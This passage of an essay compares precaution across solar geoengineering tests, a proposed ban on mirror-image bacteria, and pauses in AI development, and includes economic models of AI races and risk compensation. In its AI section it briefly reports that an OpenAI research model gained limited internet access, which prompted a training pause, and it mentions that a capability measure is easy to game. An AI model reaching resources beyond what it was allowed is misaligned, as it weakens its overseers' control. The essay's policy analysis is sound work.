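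Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker argue in *Issues in Science and Technology* that opposing research increases the danger. If nobody tests the technology, governments may wrongly believe that it offers an easy escape, or may use it untested in a panic after a climate disaster. They suspect this would have happened with iron fertilisation if opponents had kept it in the laboratory. They admit that research might only uncover more uncertainty, but think that knowing this would still restrain governments.

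This is a good argument for experiments that could show the idea is bad. It is weaker if the experiments succeed, since players in the newest laboratory games relaxed when the technology worked well. Bodansky and Parker accept that familiarity could make people complacent, and suggest tying any action on solar geoengineering to action on emissions. The non-use agreement also has a gap, since it would bind only the governments that sign it. Stardust, another start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles. If public research stopped, the remaining knowledge would belong to companies with a commercial interest in the technology.

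Small solar geoengineering experiments can show how particles clump or whether they damage ozone, but not how the monsoon would respond. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues pointed out that natural variations in weather would hide the effects of any modest trial, so measuring the climate's response would take something close to full use for a decade. Volcanoes provide some evidence. Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree after it erupted in 1991, and the effect faded within about three years, which suggests that people could stop soon after starting without lasting harm. But if they had hidden a full degree of warming for fifty years and then had to stop because of a war, most of that warming would come back within a decade or two.

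The graded rules of 1975 therefore suit the balloon experiments but give almost no guidance on using the technology, because its first proper test would also be its first use.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A cell made entirely of the opposite forms should work the same way in isolation. Evolution cannot produce such a cell, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but chemists can already make mirror versions of large proteins and of DNA strands thousands of letters long.

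In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues urged other researchers not to build a mirror cell (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). Most of the 38 authors had at first doubted that there was a serious danger, and some had treated mirror bacteria as a long-term goal.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments have found that mirror proteins resist being cut up, which immune cells must do before they can respond, and do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and immune cells kill them. Mirror bacteria that got in the same way might go on multiplying. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and other predators might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble feeding because most nutrients would have the wrong handedness,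 but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which are plentiful in nature. For these reasons, Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They also considered the Asilomar solution, a strain too weak to live outside the laboratory, and rejected it. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard. Someone who had such a strain could also remove the safeguard fairly easily, and others could copy the method. Drugs and mirror viruses might protect some people and crops, but nobody could spread them through every forest and ocean.

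If 50 laboratories each worked with mirror bacteria for 20 years, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape every year, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%, by the formula for repeated risks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An escaped strain might well die out, but if one survived, no one could undo the escape.

Mirror bacteria fit the rule against ruin that Nassim Taleb and his co-authors proposed much better than modified crops do. The paradox of precaution also doesn't apply to them, because delay would harm hardly anyone. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without living mirror cells. The biochemist Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Adamala and colleagues therefore want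 no new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules, but they would forbid attempts to create a mirror bacterium, a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins.

Agreement has come quickly by the standards of science policy, although most of it is not binding. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* recounts that nearly 100 researchers, funders and officials signed an appeal after the February 2025 Asilomar meeting, saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders will not pay for such work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to design mirror cells. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*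 calls for a global forum to define "red lines". In July 2026 a moratorium was still only a proposal.

It is hard to decide how far back to draw the line. Many people point to the mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists consider it a red line. Others want one for making drugs in a test tube. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if it were never put into a cell. Oehm thinks a line just before the disaster is too late, because even a small breach would leave the world at risk. He is probably right, since a mirror ribosome would remove one of the largest remaining obstacles to mirror life, and the drugs can wait for other methods.

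David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the forecast. He expects mirror bacteria to be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs, noting that short mirror proteins have caused strong immune responses in some animals and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. However, a computer simulation by Fady's centre suggested that few existing antibiotics would work. Attendees at a National Academies workshop also listed the immune response among the main open questions. Scientists can study it by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without using living mirror cells. The regress argument of Harris and Holm therefore fails here, because a ban on mirror bacteria would still allow the research needed to show whether they are dangerous.

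Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. That would help inspectors catch a violation early, but it wouldn't remove bacteria that had already spread. Experts estimate that the first mirror cell is 10 to 30 years away. The useful precedents from 1975 are the early warning by the people who would have done the work and the short list of experiments to avoid. The rest of the 1975 scheme, including its plan to relax the rules with experience, should not apply to living mirror cells.

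### Pauses in AI development

AI researchers followed Asilomar's example and used its name. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference there that produced 23 principles. One is that developers should cooperate so that a race doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety. The 1975 rules specified which experiments needed which precautions, so a colleague could see whether a laboratory was following them. The AI principles were too general for compliance to be checked in this way.

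In March 2023 the institute published a letter asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It cited restraint over human cloning and germline editing as evidence that society can pause a technology. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. The comparison left out the difference in commercial incentives. Embryo editing had hardly any paying customers and would have ruined the careers of most scientists who did it, whereas companies were about to earn billions from AI. Inf'OGM (2025), a French group critical of genetic engineering, says commercial involvement has also grown within biotechnology, where private companies had little part in 1975 and are now everywhere.

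The Future of Life Institute later asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support. Like the mirror-life scientists, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology. But a mirror bacterium would give people almost nothing they can't get otherwise, while supporters of advanced AI expect it to cure diseases. If they are right, a ban could also do harm by delaying those cures, which is the paradox of precaution.

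OpenAI did pause training in 2026, for its own reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt in August to reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its newest models while staff strengthened their defences. A larger run stayed on hold until the company had more evidence that models behaved as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under new procedures, staff must stop a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training then resumed without live internet access.

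These pauses resemble the biologists' 1974 pause more than the 2023 letter did, because OpenAI stopped particular work for a stated reason and restarted it behind better barriers. But the biologists' committee addressed a whole field, whereas OpenAI's competitors were free to carry on.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, though he offered to work on the problem.

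Such an agreement could be illegal. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Public statements are weak evidence of a deal, but a formal pact to hold back products would be much stronger evidence, so companies would probably want a government's approval first. The biologists of 1974 competed for discoveries and had no customers who could sue.

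Research on AI races suggests why voluntary restraint is fragile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance towards the point where disaster becomes possible. They race indefinitely if the shared risk is low and stop racing if it is high, but a slower pace is harder to sustain when each can hide its progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made participants more likely to choose a faster, unsafe option that raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied.

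### Can safety work make AI more dangerous?

Some people in AI safety think that making systems safer encourages companies to build more dangerous ones. The economist Philip Trammell gives the argument a precise form in *Notes on risk compensation*. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability of the system a company releases. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the company values survival at C + k, where k is the value of a world without the system and catastrophe counts as zero. The company therefore chooses C to maximise

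e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

which gives C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k.

If k is 0, the chance of survival is e^(−1), about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is 2, the company releases nothing after two units of safety work, and survival is certain. After four units, it releases a system of capability 2, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. After twenty, the chance falls to 41%. The company is better off by its own standards because the prize has grown, but everyone else shares the risk, as pedestrians share the risk from a driver who trusts his seat belt.

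Trammell does not claim that AI works like this. The model assumes that the prize grows without limit and that the company responds fully to every improvement in safety. One commenter on his post pointed out that the effect also requires companies to be holding back because of danger. If they are already going almost as fast as they can, there is little caution for safety work to erode. Trammell agreed that this was largely true at the time but thought it could change. The commenter added that much safety research measures danger, which can make people more careful and reduce the number of companies that underestimate it.

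OpenAI's larger run in 2026 is an example of the restraint that the model requires. The run was waiting for evidence of safety, so better safety work would have let it start sooner. But safety work is supposed to let work proceed, as the barriers at Asilomar did when they let experiments resume. This is harmful only if the barriers reduce people's fear by more than they reduce the danger. Trammell therefore prefers safety improvements that people underestimate. The record of seat belts and PrEP counts against assuming that people will take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit, although the comparison with seat belts is limited because car crashes don't threaten people who never go near a road.

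*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion by the opposite route. It argues that cautious companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead. Trammell's company speeds up because of safety research, while the cautious company here slows down, so the two effects would partly cancel within any one company. This second argument is a case for rules that apply to everybody, and the paper concludes that more should be spent on policy.

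Safety rules can also fail when they cover only some of the companies involved. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses, such as in hospitals. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can make the final product less safe, because the first company can leave more of the safety work to them. A standard that covered both avoided this in the model.
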